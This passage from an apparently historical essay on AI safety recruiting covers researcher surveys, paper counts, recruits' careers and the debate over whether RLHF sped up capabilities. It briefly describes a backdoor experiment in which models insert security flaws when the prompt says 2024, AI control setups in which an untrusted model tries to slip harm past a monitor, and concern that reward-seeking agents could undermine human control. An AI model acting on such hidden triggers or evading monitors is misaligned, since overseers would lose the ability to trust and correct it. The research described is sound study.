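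Five or six months later, 82 of the researchers answered a follow-up email. Forty-two said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said it had led them to do something new in their work. None of those 12 had said during the interview that they might be interested in alignment research. A frank conversation could apparently change the beliefs of about half of these researchers, but a recruiter who wanted them to change fields also had to offer a research problem, money or colleagues.

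The interviews are also somewhat reassuring about people who entered through near-term topics. Seventeen of the researchers worked on subjects such as robustness, privacy, fairness or interpretability, and about 82% of them accepted the first argument, compared with 58% of everyone who responded. They may have chosen those subjects because they already found such arguments plausible. Even so, an adversarial examples researcher was probably easier to interest in alignment than a computer vision researcher, who was less likely to have heard of AI safety.

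### Plainer language after 2023

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders signed it, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Someone could have signed the 2015 letter only because they wanted safer cars, but the 2023 statement addressed only extinction. By then prominent researchers could talk about extinction without losing their standing, though Bengio attributed his change of mind to ChatGPT and the speed of progress, not to anyone's choice of words.

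*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares how other groups responded to the same sentence. In a July 2023 poll of 1,001 American voters, 70% agreed with it, but in a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, only about 40% did. The surveys were done at different times, and neither group was made up of machine learning researchers. Still, plain language about extinction did not put off most of the public, though a highly educated audience could be harder to convince.

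Researchers still disagreed in 2025. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and found that many highly skilled in machine learning had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety, and that those least familiar with the ideas were the least concerned about catastrophe. If they were unconcerned because they did not know the arguments, recruiters should have explained more. But their lack of concern may have come first, since people who think a danger is imaginary have little reason to read about it. Gates's follow-up suggests that explanation has some effect, because half of those who replied reported a lasting one.

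### The complaint about present harms

Some researchers objected to talk of catastrophe because they thought it took attention away from problems that AI was already causing. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argued that tying safety to extinction shuts out people who are committed to safe AI for other reasons. They added that it may mislead the public about what safety research covers, and may lead those who doubt the extinction scenarios to oppose safety measures in general. They also thought that recent discussion may have obscured decades of engineering work on making systems reliable. They reported that people often treat existential risk as the defining feature of AI safety, which particularly concerns researchers who work on safe AI but do not share that outlook or the related ideas of effective altruism and rationalism. They wrote that this split had led to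 a "divisive and sometimes unhealthy atmosphere".

Researchers outside that debate had similar priorities. Seventeen of the people Gates interviewed thought deliberate misuse was a bigger problem than misaligned AI, and 11 thought AI was less dangerous than other large threats to humanity. The conference authors surveyed in 2019 were also more concerned about near-term problems.

The complaint that catastrophic risk drew resources away from present harms is hard to sustain for researchers and money between 2015 and 2019. The whole field was still tiny by Wiblin's 2017 estimates. About half of the Future of Life Institute's first grants went to near-term reliability, law, economics and ethics, so if anything, funders worried about catastrophe were paying for research on present problems. The complaint could still hold for public attention, because time that journalists and politicians spend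 on extinction is time they don't spend on problems like biased hiring software. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed research papers, which could not show whether public attention had shifted this way.

Critch and Krueger anticipated criticism for leaving other social problems out of their report, writing that the omission was "in no way intended as an appraisal of their importance". They also suggested that work on present ethical problems might eventually protect humanity. Shah, in praising fairness research, similarly treated present harms as practice for later ones. This reasoning probably would not satisfy someone mainly concerned with present harm, because a person whom a biased program keeps in prison has a grievance now, regardless of what the case might teach researchers about future systems.

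Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh thought the AI safety field talked too much about extinction, while MIRI thought too little of the field's research addressed the problem. Both complaints could be right, because the first was about public discussion and the second about what researchers worked on.

### Counting the drift

People who feared dilution thought that "AI safety" would come to mean ordinary reliability research. Testing this requires separating the share of papers about catastrophic risk from their number. If 10 of 20 safety papers dealt with it in one year and 100 of 1,000 did a decade later, the share would have fallen from 50% to 10% while the number grew tenfold. In that case, the milder message would have done harm only if a blunter one would have led to more than 100 such papers, or if the other 900 had used up money and supervisors that the 100 needed.

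A good test would give a random sample of self-described safety papers from each year to readers who did not know the dates or authors. The readers would judge whether each paper gave catastrophic risk as a reason for the research, and whether its problem would still matter in a system far more capable than today's. The second question is needed because many researchers left out their motives. Christiano and his colleagues mentioned theirs only briefly in the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) includes a worksheet for researchers to analyse how their own safety papers bear on existential risk. Outside readers could use the same worksheet, and would have less reason to judge the papers generously.

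Tracking individual researchers would also help. If many people who wrote their first safety paper on adversarial examples in 2018 were publishing on alignment by 2024, the milder message would have worked as its supporters hoped, even if most safety papers were still about robustness.

Existing counts give only parts of this picture. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, found a significant increase in publications from 2015 and identified value alignment as the most important long-term topic. But how large the field looks depends heavily on the definition. The *AI safety* page of the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research project at Georgetown University, counts 11,170 articles with American authors from 2017 to 2022, or 36% of the total, which implies about 31,000 articles worldwide. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* requires only that an article be closely related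 to making AI perform its intended functions with few harmful side effects, a standard that a great deal of ordinary engineering meets.

At the strict end, Riedel and Deibel set out in 2020 to collect in *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* only research "motivated by, and substantively informing" the safety of transformative AI. They found the rule difficult to apply. When a reader asked about several missing robustness papers, they replied that such work would probably have happened even if nobody had been worried about transformative AI. They added the papers for now but expected to remove them at the next review. The reader objected that the database already included DeepMind papers on almost identical topics. The rule could thus include one paper and exclude another on the same problem because of who had written them.

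Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh came closest to sorting the literature by subject. In November 2023 they searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work for papers on AI or machine learning that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers cited in influential safety work, read the results and kept 383, which they divided into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled training data, and the smallest with undesirable behaviour. The most influential papers in the smallest group were about corrigibility and agents that can modify their own code, which are among the topics that most concerned MIRI.

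Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argued from the range of subjects that safety should be defined broadly, but someone who feared dilution could cite the same ranking as proof of it. Neither reading is secure, because searching for "robust" brings in many papers by people who had never heard of the dispute, and the review left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where much of the discussion of catastrophic risk takes place.

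A more recent count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, found 2,328 safety papers in conference proceedings. Only nine dealt with control, which means preventing harm from an AI system even if the system is trying to cause it. Another five dealt with model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study the problem. Together these make up 0.6% of the papers, but both topics are fairly new and other papers may address catastrophic risk in other ways, so the share for catastrophic risk as a whole may be higher. About 600 of the papers had a confirmed connection to a safety organisation, training programme or funder. The remaining three-quarters may have come from mainstream researchers who took up safety on their own, as recruiters wanted, or who applied the name to work they would have done anyway.

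The best support for the fear of dilution is what newcomers had to read. In June 2020 Critch and Krueger knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed extinction from AI at length, though they were familiar with the main ones, including MIRI's, the research priorities that accompanied the 2015 letter, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". People deeply worried about extinction had written some of these agendas, but a student who learned the subject from them could easily have missed that motivation.

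The Open Phil AI Fellowship is evidence to the contrary. Few fellows in the first two classes described their aim as alignment, but most of the 2022 class did. The Future of Life Institute's involvement in the 2022 class explains some of the change, but fellows had still become much more willing to say they wanted to work on alignment.

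## Where the recruits were by 2026

Most of the best-known safety recruits of 2016–2019 were still working on AI safety or running an AI company in the mid-2020s, but few had stayed at the labs that first hired them. The largest group had gone to Anthropic. Others had started nonprofits or joined government institutes that test AI models. The 15 Open Phil fellows of 2018 and 2019 mostly became academics or joined companies, and hardly any made safety their main work.

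### From OpenAI to Anthropic

Amodei joined OpenAI to work on safety, but he became vice-president of research and oversaw the language models GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020). A language model is a network that learns to write, summarise and answer questions by predicting the next word in a huge collection of text. Tom Brown, a co-author of the paper on learning from human preferences, was the lead author of the GPT-3 paper.

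In 2020 Jared Kaplan, a physicist, and Sam McCandlish, the former OpenAI Fellow, led a study of how such models improve with size. They found that prediction error falls roughly in proportion to N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters, as long as data and computing power do not run short. A model with ten times as many parameters has about 16% less error. Before paying to train a larger model, a laboratory now had good reason to expect that it would be better.

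Seven former OpenAI employees, led by Amodei and his sister Daniela, founded Anthropic in 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. Olah, Brown and McCandlish were among them, so at least four of the seven had written one of the early safety papers or come through OpenAI's training programme. Anthropic calls itself an "AI safety and research company". It also trains and sells its own language models, called Claude, because its founders believed that safety researchers need to work on the most advanced systems, a view Amodei had held at OpenAI.

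Olah built up Anthropic's interpretability research. Catherine Olsson joined him there after making grants at Open Philanthropy. She had once advised people to join a laboratory with a plan for influencing it, but Anthropic's founders already shared her concerns. In 2022 she was lead author of a study of "induction heads", small mechanisms inside a language model that let it recognise a pattern from earlier in a text and continue it.

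Anthropic grew from roughly 300 employees in December 2023 to about 3,000 by May 2026, according to The Information. When it filed confidentially to go public in June 2026, the company was valued at $965 billion and Amodei was its chief executive (Garfinkle, 2026, *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first*).

### New nonprofits and government posts

Christiano also left OpenAI in 2021, but he founded a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), to do theoretical work on alignment. Beth Barnes, the former CHAI intern, started a group there that tested whether new models could do dangerous things, such as copying themselves to other computers. In 2023 the group became a separate nonprofit, METR.

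Buck Shlegeris left MIRI and co-founded Redwood Research in 2021. Daniel Ziegler moved there from OpenAI and led a deliberately narrow project to get a language model to continue stories without ever describing an injury. His team searched for prompts that made the model fail and trained it on those failures. Failures became harder to find, but people could still find them, so the method was far from guaranteeing that a model would never fail, even on a simple task.

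Redwood later turned to control. In a typical arrangement, a weaker model that developers trust checks the work of a stronger model they don't trust, and people examine the most suspicious cases. Researchers test the arrangement by having the stronger model try to get something harmful past the checks. In December 2025 Rohin Shah told Wiblin that control was probably the outside research most useful to Google DeepMind. He expected the company to rely on similar arguments in the medium term to show that its Gemini models were safe to use internally.

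AI control research gives some support to people who favoured recruiting worried programmers. Shlegeris worked at MIRI, which had largely stopped publishing, and his later work on it influenced a leading laboratory from outside. Shah's praise is good evidence of that influence because he works for the laboratory, not for Redwood.

Governments began hiring from the same small group. Christiano became head of AI safety at the new US AI Safety Institute in 2024. Geoffrey Irving, an early member of OpenAI's safety team, went to DeepMind and then became chief scientist of the British government's institute. Anca Dragan, one of the Berkeley professors Open Philanthropy had funded, went to Google DeepMind to lead safety work.

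### The end of the Superalignment team

Jan Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI in early 2021. Two years later he and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, began leading its Superalignment team. AXRP's *24* (2023), a podcast interview with Leike, describes the team's aim of solving the alignment of superintelligent AI within four years. The team planned to build an AI system about as good as a person at alignment research, make sure it was trustworthy, and then use it to solve the rest of the problem. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then.

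The team lasted less than a year. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI dispersed the other members among its research groups. Leike wrote publicly that OpenAI had put new products ahead of safety and that his team had often struggled to get enough computing power. He joined Anthropic the same month. He co-leads its Alignment Science team, according to MATS's page *Jan Leike*.

This episode bears on the old dispute about whether safety staff could influence a laboratory. Leike had a senior post, a public promise of resources and the chief scientist as his partner, far more than Ziegler had when he hoped colleagues would listen to him. Leike still concluded that he could not do the work properly at OpenAI. But he could take his skills to a competitor, and the risk of losing such people gives a laboratory some reason to keep them satisfied.

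### Eight careers compared

The table gives the latest confirmed post of eight prominent recruits. Some may have moved since the date shown.

| Person | Where they worked in 2016–2019 | Latest confirmed post | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Google Brain, OpenAI | Chief executive, Anthropic | June 2026 |
| Chris Olah | Google Brain, OpenAI | Co-founder and interpretability researcher, Anthropic | 2025 |
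| Paul Christiano | OpenAI | Head of ARC, OpenAI Foundation board member, US government adviser | November 2026 |
| Jan Leike | DeepMind | Co-leader of Alignment Science, Anthropic | 2025 |
| Rohin Shah | CHAI (PhD student) | Head of AGI Safety and Alignment, Google DeepMind | December 2025 |
| Catherine Olsson | OpenAI, Google Brain | Anthropic | 2025 |
| Daniel Ziegler | OpenAI | Anthropic | 2024 |
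| Buck Shlegeris | MIRI | Chief executive, Redwood Research | 2025 |

Five of the eight went to Anthropic, as did Evan Hubinger, whom MIRI had hired in 2019. In 2024 he, Ziegler and colleagues published an experiment in which they trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert security flaws when the year was 2024. The usual safety training, including reinforcement learning, did not remove the hidden behaviour from the largest models.

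Some of the funders' staff also joined Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who had made the case for Open Philanthropy's entry into the field, joined in 2025. Carlsmith had led research at Open Philanthropy into whether advanced AI would come soon and be dangerous. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he announced that he was leaving after almost seven years to help design Claude's character.

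Shah began safety research in 2017 and remained more optimistic than most of his colleagues. He told Wiblin that no argument had convinced him that AI systems would end up with catastrophically wrong goals by default, although he thought the possibility justified a lot of effort. His main difficulty at Google DeepMind was putting known safety measures into practice. Gemini has to follow instructions, respond quickly, speak many languages and meet perhaps a hundred other requirements, and a change that improves one can unexpectedly damage another. His team therefore needed more software engineers than it had two years earlier, and had less need for people who wanted to find the ideal method and write a paper about it. Many of the worried programmers whom 80,000 Hours had advised in 2018 would have suited such jobs.

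Shah advised outsiders to treat AI companies as apathetic rather than hostile. He thought the companies did care but could make only a few safety changes at a time, so outsiders should explain exactly what to change and why it would not interfere with anything else. He also thought company safety teams were probably the biggest technical influence on whether AI systems are safe. He runs such a team, so he is not a neutral judge. Leike's experience at OpenAI also shows how quickly a company can remove that influence.

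In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, appointed Christiano to its board and to the board's Safety and Security Committee. He remained a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, but would take no part there in matters involving OpenAI or in evaluating any company's models. He had earlier been one of the first trustees of the body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, a position he left in 2024 to join the government.

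The committee can halt the release of a model, which no member of OpenAI's safety team could do in 2018. That power may matter less if the main danger comes from training a model or using it inside the company. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three.

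Some people in AI safety were dismayed. One, who had also been affiliated with OpenAI, argued that the companies had captured much of the field and that Christiano could no longer be candid about them. Other people thought it reasonable for some thoughtful people to join powerful institutions and lose some freedom to speak, while others stayed independent. Christiano confirmed that when he left OpenAI he had signed its standard agreement, which restricted criticism, and said that he held no shares in the company. He was still speaking bluntly two months after joining the board. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano saw a one-in-three chance of an AI able to overthrow the government within a year if nothing slowed progress.

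### The 15 fellows

The next table sorts the 2018 and 2019 fellows by their work. Each fellow goes in the first class that fits:

- **Safety:** AI safety is the main subject of their job or research programme.
- **Academic:** they work at a university in machine learning or a neighbouring field, on subjects related to safety or on AI more generally.
- **Company:** they work for a company that develops AI, or mainly try to make AI more capable outside a university.
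- **Other:** they do something else.

The posts are the latest known, mostly from 2025, and some fellows will have moved by late 2026. A question mark means the post or the class is doubtful.

| Fellow | Chosen | Latest known post | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aditi Raghunathan | 2018 | Assistant professor, Carnegie Mellon | Academic? |
| Chris Maddison | 2018 | Assistant professor, Toronto | Academic |
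| Felix Berkenkamp | 2018 | Researcher, Bosch | Company? |
| Jon Gauthier | 2018 | Postdoctoral neuroscientist, University of California, San Francisco | Other? |
| Michael Janner | 2018 | Not known | Unclassified |
| Noam Brown | 2018 | Researcher, OpenAI | Company |
| Ruth Fong | 2018 | Teaching faculty, Princeton | Academic? |
| Aidan Gomez | 2019 | Chief executive, Cohere | Company |
| Andrew Ilyas | 2019 | Postdoctoral fellow, Stanford | Academic |
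| Julius Adebayo | 2019 | Co-founder, Guide Labs | Company? |
| Lydia Liu | 2019 | Assistant professor, Princeton | Academic |
| Max Simchowitz | 2019 | Assistant professor, Carnegie Mellon | Academic |
| Pratyusha Kalluri | 2019 | Researcher, Stanford | Academic? |
| Siddharth Karamcheti | 2019 | Joining the faculty at Georgia Tech | Academic? |
| Smitha Milli | 2019 | Researcher, Meta | Company? |

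Eight of the 15 were academics and five worked for companies. None clearly made safety their main work, but three came close. Raghunathan's group studies why models fail in unfamiliar conditions and how to make them reliable. Adebayo's company builds models whose reasoning people can inspect. Milli still studies how systems should learn what people want, including how well social media rankings match what users want. Counting all three as safety researchers would bring the share to 20%.

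The other question marks have simpler causes. Bosch develops AI for its industrial products, but AI is not its main business. Fong's post is mainly for teaching. Kalluri studies who benefits from AI research, including how much computer vision research is used for surveillance. Gauthier could count as an academic in a neighbouring field. According to Open Philanthropy, he spent time at Google Brain and OpenAI before his doctorate, with Sutskever among his advisers, so he knew the industry well when he chose to study the brain.

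Brown's and Gomez's careers fit the fear that the fellowship would help people who made AI more capable. Brown joined OpenAI in 2023 and worked on its first reasoning models, which produce a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. He had learned from poker how much a program gains by searching for a good move during play instead of relying only on earlier training, and the reasoning models similarly use extra computing power while answering. Before winning the fellowship, Gomez co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all large language models. In the year he won it, he co-founded Cohere, which sells language models to businesses. Before an international summit on AI safety in 2023, he said that talk of doomsday distracted people from nearer dangers such as misinformation.

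Both men would probably have done this work without the fellowship, so it had little effect on AI capabilities through them. But it also failed to turn them towards safety.

The professors are better evidence for Dewey's plan. At least four fellows could supervise their own students by 2025, and a professor can work on safety without making it their main research subject. Maddison, for example, co-wrote a 2023 paper on finding risky behaviour in AI agents. Testers usually have to build each email account or bank website that an agent might misuse. In the paper's method, a second language model imitates these tools, so testers can cover many situations with little effort. It is less clear whether the fellowship led to the professors' safety work. Raghunathan was a student of Percy Liang, whom Open Philanthropy was already paying to work on safety, so she might have chosen similar research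 without her own award.

Later fellows included more people who made safety their career. Dan Hendrycks, from the 2020 class, co-founded the Center for AI Safety, and his classmate Ethan Perez went on to lead safety research at Anthropic. These two cases cannot show that selection improved, since many more safety jobs existed by the time Hendrycks and Perez finished their doctorates.

### The charge of speeding up capabilities

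Critics of safety recruiting say it brought forward the technology it was meant to make safe. They point to the staff who helped build large language models and to the training method that helped turn those models into popular products.

Amodei's career is their best example of the first. He was hired to lead safety research, then oversaw GPT-3, and now runs Anthropic, one of the companies competing to build the most capable models. According to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), Anthropic raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion when it sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, the largest such sale ever. Wiblin had estimated that the whole safety field spent $9 million in 2017, about one nine-thousandth of what Anthropic raised.

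The day before the sale, the Center for AI Safety published a statement criticising the risks Anthropic was taking. More than 1,000 people signed it, including Nobel laureates and winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Hendrycks leads the Center, so his account of the statement is partisan. He was also an Open Phil fellow, which shows how deeply the people these programmes supported had come to disagree.

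Safety recruiting is not solely to blame for Amodei's later work. He was already a machine learning researcher at Baidu, where he had seen speech recognition improve as networks and datasets grew, and he would probably have worked on larger models somewhere. Very large language models would also have appeared without him, because Google had invented the transformer and had the money to scale it up. Safety's appeal as a recruiting argument deserves more blame. OpenAI and later Anthropic attracted talented people partly by promising to take the dangers seriously, and many of those people then worked on making models more capable. Without their shared concern about safety, Anthropic's founders might not have left OpenAI together and started another leading AI company.

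The second part of the charge concerns learning from human preferences. Christiano and Leike published the method together in 2017, though other researchers had trained systems from human judgements before them. Patel credits Christiano with inventing it, and MATS credits Leike with building the prototype at DeepMind. In 2019 Ziegler was lead author of a paper that applied the method to language models. After its initial training on text, a language model continues whatever it receives, so it may answer a question with more questions. Developers later turned such models into assistants by training them to imitate good answers that people had written, then applying the 2017 method, with people ranking the model's answers instead of comparing video clips.

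While learning to earn high rewards, the model could discover strange text that the reward predictor mistakenly scores highly. Ziegler and his colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original model. If r is the predicted score of an answer, P is the probability that the new model gives that answer and P₀ is the probability that the original model would have given it, training maximises the average of

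r − β log(P / P₀).

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. If the new model becomes much more likely than the original to give a certain answer, that answer needs a much higher score to offset the penalty.

OpenAI used this approach for InstructGPT, which it described in early 2022. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters, trained with human feedback, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT followed that November and reached a huge audience within weeks. Microsoft soon invested billions more in OpenAI, and Google hurried to release a competing product. Leike worked on both InstructGPT and ChatGPT.

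Christiano defended the research in a January 2023 essay. He had worked on the simple case, where people can judge a system's behaviour, because researchers needed to solve it before they could study the harder case, where they can't. He thought the research had little effect on the pace of AI, because training a model to imitate good answers would have worked nearly as well at the time, and companies would have adopted human feedback anyway once it became valuable enough. He also argued that keeping models awkward to use might only delay progress. People would underestimate the models for longer, then face a more sudden change when they found out what the models could do.

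His critics answered that a delay would have been valuable. Even if another laboratory had released a successful chatbot two years later, safety researchers and governments would have had two more years to work and prepare. They also doubted that progress would have caught up. Much of the money for larger models came after ChatGPT had shown investors that the technology could sell, so without that success companies would have had fewer chips and less money when people finally noticed the technology. Some added that feedback makes a model look more trustworthy than it is, because it rewards answers people like, whether or not they are true.

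OpenAI's own comparison partly supports both sides. Imitating good answers, without any feedback, accounted for part of InstructGPT's improvement over GPT-3, as Christiano would expect, and feedback then improved it further. It seems chatbots could have succeeded without this further gain, though it may have determined when one first became good enough for the public to notice. The method probably brought that moment forward by months rather than years, because several companies already had capable language models and strong reasons to make them easier to use.

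Amodei said in 2017 that his safety work might speed up AI "a little bit". That estimate still seems roughly right for the preferences paper, but it was far too low for his whole career at OpenAI and Anthropic. Critics who don't separate the paper's effect from his career's weaken their case, because most of the acceleration came from safety-minded people who went on to build larger models, and much less came from safety research.

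Safety research and capabilities research can be hard to tell apart. Shah told Wiblin that the alignment research he favours, which fixes the failures of current models and those expected soon, looks "very, very, very similar to capabilities research". He was explaining why AI that speeds up one should also speed up the other. Because of this similarity, companies can also use many safety results to improve their products, and people who learn to do safety research can easily move to other work.

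The defence also depends on what the research achieved for safety, and by 2026 Christiano's assessment was bleak. Patel reports that he gave no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and that he wanted laboratories to pause work on better algorithms until they could protect their models and research secrets from theft. In his September statement he also warned that developers were training AI agents to get as much reward as they could, which might motivate the agents to undermine human control. This is the problem of the machine that tampers with its reward sensor. Human feedback had not solved it, though it had made current systems far more likely to follow instructions and had given researchers real failures to study.

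### Who kept track of the recruits

Little data exists to settle these disputes. Google, OpenAI and CHAI announced what some of their trainees did next, but did not regularly report on them in later years. CFAR counted jobs and internships in 2019, soon after many participants had attended its workshops for computer scientists. AI Safety Camp had a proper follow-up only because its organisers paid Arb Research for one. Open Philanthropy describes its fellows' research at the time they were selected, and its page for the 2019 class still lists Gomez as a doctoral student.

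Programmes had understandable reasons not to do more. They had few staff, who were already short of time. People change jobs and stop answering email, and a researcher's most important work may come ten years after a fellowship. A poor result could also put off donors. But funders were spending millions on field-building, and a yearly check of each recruit's employer and main subject would have taken a few days.

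MATS, which started later, collects much more. In the third quarter of 2025 it asked its alumni where they worked, what they had published, whether they had received funding and how the programme had helped. It received 123 replies, from every cohort since the first, and analysed 106. About 64% had published something since taking part. The share was highest in the older cohorts, as one would expect, because the newest participants had had little time to write a paper.

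The figures for employment are less reliable. The cohorts in MATS's table add up to 101 of 106 people at an AI safety organisation and 86 at a leading AI laboratory. At least 81 must therefore be in both groups, which is possible only if MATS counts most jobs at these laboratories as safety jobs. Its summary, however, puts 50% to 80% or more of respondents at safety organisations. The table also places all 18 people from the newest cohort at leading laboratories, although they had only just finished the programme or were still in it. The most likely explanation seems to be a mistake in sorting the answers.

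The summary also differs from the table on how MATS helped. The summary describes professional connections and a stronger CV as the main benefits, ahead of direct improvement in skills, but in the table 32 people named better research or technical skills, 30 named a stronger CV and 24 named professional connections.

Even with perfect sorting, such a survey would overstate the programme's success. Suppose that 400 people have taken part and half now work in AI safety. Of the 200 in safety, 100 reply. Of the 200 who left the field, only 24 reply, because some are embarrassed and others have lost interest. As a result, 81% of respondents work in safety, although the true figure for all participants is 50%. Sending the questionnaire to more people would not help if the same kinds of people kept ignoring it. The organisers would have to look up the people who did not answer, for example through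 their public profiles or recent papers. MATS acknowledges the problem and treats its results as an upper limit on its impact.

The answers about how MATS helped are also hard to interpret because many alumni had help from elsewhere. A hand count of more than 600 participants across nine AI fellowships, including MATS, found that 21.5% had done at least one other fellowship. If each programme claims such a person as its own success, the combined total counts that person more than once.

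None of these figures separates safety work from capabilities work inside a company. Someone who looks for dangerous flaws in a new model and someone who makes the next model more powerful may have the same employer. Critics who accuse recruiting programmes of supplying the AI industry with staff need this distinction, as do people defending the programmes. Job titles would help little, because researchers often change projects without changing titles. Asking people to describe their last year's work, and having someone else classify the answers, would be more informative.

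MATS has begun to collect records that could support a better test. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 programme. For its main research track it gave applicants a score, made up of

0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical ability + 0.15 × soft skills,

and the best 600 or so could then apply to particular mentors, who made about 120 offers. This cutoff would allow the kind of comparison that Thomas-Walters proposed. The difficulty is that passing it did not guarantee a place. Only about one in five of those who passed received an offer, and the proportion was probably lower among those who had only just passed. If one in ten of them got in, and the programme raised a participant's chance of a safety career by 30 percentage points, the two groups would differ by only three points, too little to detect among a few hundred people. MATS could learn more by choosing at random between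 applicants whom a mentor considers equally good, and then checking on all of them five years later.
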